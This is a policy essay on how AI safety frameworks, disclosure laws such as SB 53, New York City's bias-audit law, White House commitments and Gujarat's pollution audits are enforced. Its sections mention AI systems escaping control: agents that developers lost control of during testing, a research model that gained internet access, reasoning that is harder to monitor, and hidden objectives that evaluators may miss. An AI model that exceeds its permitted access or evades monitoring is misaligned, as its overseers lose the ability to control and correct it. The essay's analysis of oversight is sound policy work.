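If the state wins, the case will show that written assurances can be used against a company that ignores them. The complaint also shows how little the published documents revealed. According to the state, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure came out of an investigation, and even then, the state says, the company answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages.

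### The company writes the standard

The main objection to this approach is that the company writes the document it is judged by. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the Code tells providers when to disclose something but lets them decide what is relevant and how fully to justify it. In one of the paper's examples, OpenAI acknowledged in its report on GPT-6 Astra that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable, but released the model anyway, treating its alignment as the main safeguard. A regulator that only compared OpenAI's conduct with its documents would find no breach there, because OpenAI had disclosed the decision.

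But Martino Lena could criticize the decision because it was in a public document, and she proposes more disclosure as the remedy. She wants the AI Office to keep a public list of the points where developers make such judgment calls. Every provider would have to state and explain its choice at each point, so the Office could compare companies and challenge the outliers.

More disclosure would not satisfy Collman, Rogero and Brewer. Their essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, gives their own views on frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, the latest from March 2025. None of the frameworks stated how much risk the company would accept after applying its safeguards, or described a process for estimating that risk. The frameworks planned for foreseeable dangers, so a company could keep every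 promise and still expose the public to a danger it had not thought of. NASA, by contrast, often publishes its estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure and the thresholds at which it would stop.

Collman and colleagues want companies to publish such a number even if it is a guess, so that others can challenge it. They also believe that building superintelligence with current knowledge would most likely end in disaster, so few companies' estimates would satisfy them. Their point about acceptable risk does not depend on that belief, because without a stated limit, nobody can say that a company has exceeded it. The Code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to set and justify criteria for acceptable risk, but each company still chooses its own.

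Enforcement can make this problem worse, because a company that faces penalties for breaking a promise has a reason to promise less. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. The more detailed policy stayed voluntary, and in February 2026 Anthropic removed its central commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Gallagher argues that an auditor who checked Anthropic against the thinner document would probably pass the company, so audits need standards that the company did not write.

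The fullest answer is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by lead writer Scott Singer, Ziosi and eleven others. The report says SB 53 lets companies design their own safeguards because they hold much of the expertise, but requires them to disclose their evidence and gives public bodies a role in checking it. How well this works will depend on choices California makes early on, such as how detailed a framework must be and how officials sort through incident reports. If the state required more detail, a document like Anthropic's would be harder to defend.

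The Carnegie report also says that California must strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. For now, the state relies more on trust than on verification. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic and one of their advisers has joined OpenAI, though the report calls for closer scrutiny of the AI industry.

### Whether the rules get stricter

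The Carnegie writers call SB 53 a first step and expect its disclosures to inform stronger laws. The record so far is mixed. Voluntary frameworks became legal duties in about two years, and Illinois added the outside evaluations that California and New York had dropped. But in that time Newsom also vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws but proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks.

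Learning from documents also takes time. Wildeford, who thinks voluntary commitments are a good place to start, points out that aviation had decades to turn its practices into law, while AI systems can go from guessing at random to outperforming people on a task in two or three years. Safety law has often advanced after disasters, as when Pennsylvania passed its first dam-safety law after the Austin Dam collapsed in 1911 and killed 78 people. Wildeford worries that an AI failure could be too large for anyone to write a law afterward.

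## What happened when AI audits and pledges were checked

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to obtain a new bias audit each year for any software they use that makes hiring or promotion decisions or weighs heavily in them. They must also publish a summary of the audit on their website and notify candidates that they use the tool. The law prescribes how to measure bias and requires an independent auditor, so it avoids two weaknesses that critics see in the EU's conformity assessment. It has applied since July 2023, long enough for outsiders to check the results.

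### What a bias audit measures

For a tool that picks candidates, the auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each racial group and each combination of the two. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

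Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, US agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 has no such threshold. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without violating this law, though it might lose a discrimination case under another law. Illinois, by contrast, has banned employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating since January 1, 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

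The auditor must report how many applicants did not state their sex or race, but leaves them out of the impact ratio. If 20 more people applied in the example, and the tool rejected them all, the impact ratio for sex would not change if none of them had stated their sex.

| Who the 20 were | Men's selection rate | Women's selection rate | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown, so left out | 50/100 = 50% | 40/100 = 40% | 0.80 |
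| All women | 50/100 = 50% | 40/120 = 33% | 0.67 |
| Ten men and ten women | 50/110 = 45% | 40/110 = 36% | 0.80 |
| All men | 50/120 = 42% | 40/100 = 40% | 0.96 |

The published figure would be 0.80 in every case.

Gerchick and colleagues wanted to know how often such gaps could matter. Because the city keeps no public register, they spent 18 months searching the websites of employers, software vendors and auditors. They found 44 reports, containing 116 audits, published by early November 2024. They copied the results into one dataset and checked every entry by hand against the original.

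In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing, and several audits had far more applicants without this information than with it. The researchers calculated the lowest and highest selection rates that the missing data allowed for each group. If a tool selected *s* of *n* known women and *x* applicants did not give their sex, the women's true rate could be as low as *s*/(*n* + *x*) or as high as (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*). In audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing this information, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, which puts every missing applicant in the same group. The figure fell to 28% when the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others.

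The audits had other faults that readers could not detect from the ratios. Auditors may use test data when an employer has too few real applicant records, and 16% of the reports relied on it. One audit used scores from a random number generator, which would produce similar results for men and women however biased the tool was. Auditors may also pool records from several employers that use the same tool, so a company can publish an audit with little or no data of its own. Audits of tools from the vendor HireVue that JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies posted seemed to share some results.

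Audits of tools that score candidates can miss disparities. The auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median, but employers choose their own cut-offs. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 candidates, and 15 of them are men, a woman's chance of an interview is a third of a man's.

An impact ratio compares a group's selection rate with that of the most selected group, so it should never exceed 1. Yet 54% of the audits reported at least one ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups to include in the comparison.

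Gerchick and colleagues attributed only a small part of these problems to breaches of the law. Employers could comply with it and still publish documents that were a poor guide to their tools, which is strong evidence for the charge of compliance theater. But the researchers saw only published documents, so they could not tell how many of the tools discriminated.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, always for a racial group or a combination of race and sex. Ratios for small groups vary a lot by chance, so a single low one does not prove discrimination. It is still a warning, and Local Law 144 does not require anyone to act on it. Some companies used audits to reassure people. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the researchers could not find the number of applicants in each group in the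 public version of the audit.

### Whether anyone checks

Most employers published neither an audit report nor a notice to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. The researchers then verified the students' findings and wrote to the employers, and ended up with audit reports from 18 of them and notices from 13. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the results are weak evidence about shops or warehouses.

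The other 373 employers may not have broken the law. Under the city's rules, a tool needs an audit only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could buy the same software and only one might need an audit, depending on how they used its scores. Nobody can tell from an employer's website whether it needed one.

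Wright and colleagues call this state null compliance. Outsiders cannot tell whether a missing document is a breach, because each employer decides whether the law applies to it. An employer with no posted audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the law, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have an audit that it prefers to hide. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

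Hiding an audit can make financial sense. A fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 over a year, but publishing a low impact ratio gives plaintiffs evidence for a discrimination case, which can cost much more. In a companion study, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it, and that many tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Yet in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine of 386 ratios were below the rule's 0.8 threshold. Selective publication would explain the difference, although the data cannot prove it.

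The city can demand information from employers, so it could have learned more than the students did. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, assessed how well the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law in its first two years. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the public posting. Nobody has established that all 17 were breaches.

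Researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled lists of employers with published audits, and the 32 companies came from those lists. The department's review therefore missed employers that had posted nothing, and any evasion would be among them. The department relied mainly on complaints about those employers. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer instead.

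This is partly because the city gave the job to an agency that was not equipped for it. In June 2025, the department's commissioner told the city council that it was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources for the law (Mayuga 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She added that the department had not received many complaints.

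In its reply to the Comptroller, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That is unsurprising, since most test complaints were misrouted and the department had not looked at employers without audits. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and more use of the city's technology experts. But Timko and Schmidt, whose firm carries out bias audits, report that the department declined to study why so few people complained or to set up a way to find violations without complaints. It also would not commit to investigating all of the Comptroller's potential violations.

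Enforcement may become tougher. Sam Levine, who once ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner in 2026. The mayor has since given the department more money and staff, and algorithmic decision-making is among Levine's early priorities, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). More investigators could find missing audits, but unless the law also limits bias, perfect enforcement would only ensure that every covered employer published its ratios.

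Much of the New York record therefore shows avoidance and weak enforcement rather than box-ticking. A clearer definition, a public register and a working complaints line would help with those failures, but they would not improve an audit based on random scores.

### Whether duties and pledges change conduct

Even a poor document could do some good if preparing it made a company behave better, but there is little evidence of this in New York. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but chose not to use them for jobs in the city because of the law. That is a change in conduct, but it benefits applicants only if the recruiters who replaced the software are fairer.

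The most systematic check on AI developers covers the voluntary commitments that the White House secured from 15 companies in 2023 and from Apple in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average was about 53%.

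A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have kept its word. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their model weights, the files needed to run a copy of the model, but publishing details of those defenses could help thieves. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. High scores can also mislead. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated sound and images, partly because many of them had no models that generate either and received full marks anyway.

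The scores also cannot show what the pledges changed, because Wang and colleagues did not measure what the companies did before they signed. Early signatories scored higher than later ones, but the researchers suspect that the early signers' business practices were already closer to the commitments. Every company received credit for reporting what its model could do, which it had commercial reasons to advertise. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what would count as fulfilling them and require companies to publish the evidence.

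For *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) held a 90-minute workshop in November 2025 with eight staff of a start-up that makes AI software for industrial training. The company's products were not high-risk under the EU AI Act, but its managers wanted to prepare in case later ones were. The staff discussed 14 requirements from the Act and placed each on a chart by effort and impact.

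Technical documentation, data governance and formal risk management fell in the corner of the chart labeled "Money Pit", meaning high effort and low impact. Developers called the value of documentation beyond compliance "negligible". They thought much better of logging. The team installed software that records each step the AI system takes, which addressed a requirement of the Act and helped engineers trace errors that customers had described badly. Staff also rated highly the requirements that helped users, such as giving clear instructions and telling people when they are dealing with AI.

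The workshop collected the predictions of eight people, and one of the researchers was the company's own AI governance officer. The staff also judged each requirement mainly by what it did for the product and its users, while defenders of written duties value documentation because it lets outsiders find mistakes, a benefit that an engineer may never see. Even the logging software is weak evidence that rules change conduct, since the team already wanted it for debugging. The workshop does suggest that box-ticking is likely when developers believe a document serves only auditors, because they then have little reason to put much thought into it.

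OpenAI made a larger change in September 2026, when it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. The pause lasted from September 20 to October 1 and followed an incident in which a research model gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company now runs frontier training without live internet access. The order of events suggests that the incident caused the pause. OpenAI's safety framework may have helped managers decide that the incident was serious enough to pause for, but crediting the framework would require evidence that they were following one of its rules or would have carried on without it.

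### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

None of these studies compared similar companies with and without a particular kind of audit. Economists have made that comparison for factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants with a high potential to pollute had to submit a yearly environmental audit by an auditor they chose and paid. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

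Researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to the new audit system and left the rest under the old one. In the new system, the researchers chose which auditor visited each plant and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Technical staff later repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

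Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to wrongly report a reading as within the limit. The plants they visited then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts.

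The old audits were compliance theater in a strict sense, because plants obtained the required report and kept polluting. The same type of audit reduced pollution once the plant no longer controlled the auditor's pay and someone rechecked the work. But the researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed.

New York could copy much of Gujarat's approach to pollution audits for hiring tools. Local Law 144 bars auditors from having a financial stake in the employer, but the employer still selects and pays the auditor. The city could collect the fees, assign the auditors and have a second auditor recalculate a sample of impact ratios from the original applicant records. It would also need some consequence for a bad result. Gujarat had legal limits on pollution and a regulator that could close a plant, so an accurate reading could cost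 the owner money.

The trial is a weaker guide to auditing the most capable AI models. An inspector can check a chimney's smoke reading by measuring again, but a second team of evaluators that runs the same tests on a model may miss the same hidden objective as the first. Few organizations have the skills or the access to evaluate such models, so a regulator would have only a small pool of auditors to assign at random.

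Proposals for independent AI auditing deal with some of these obstacles. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, surveyed audit systems in finance, environmental protection and health. They concluded that audits alone are unlikely to hold the makers of algorithms to account, and that lawmakers need to design the institutions around audits so that outsiders can take part effectively. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, worry that having many inconsistent audit standards could do harm. They want a permanent board to develop audit methods and update them as the technology changes. Such a board could have told New York's auditors how to calculate an impact ratio, but employers would still choose and pay those auditors unless the city changed that too.
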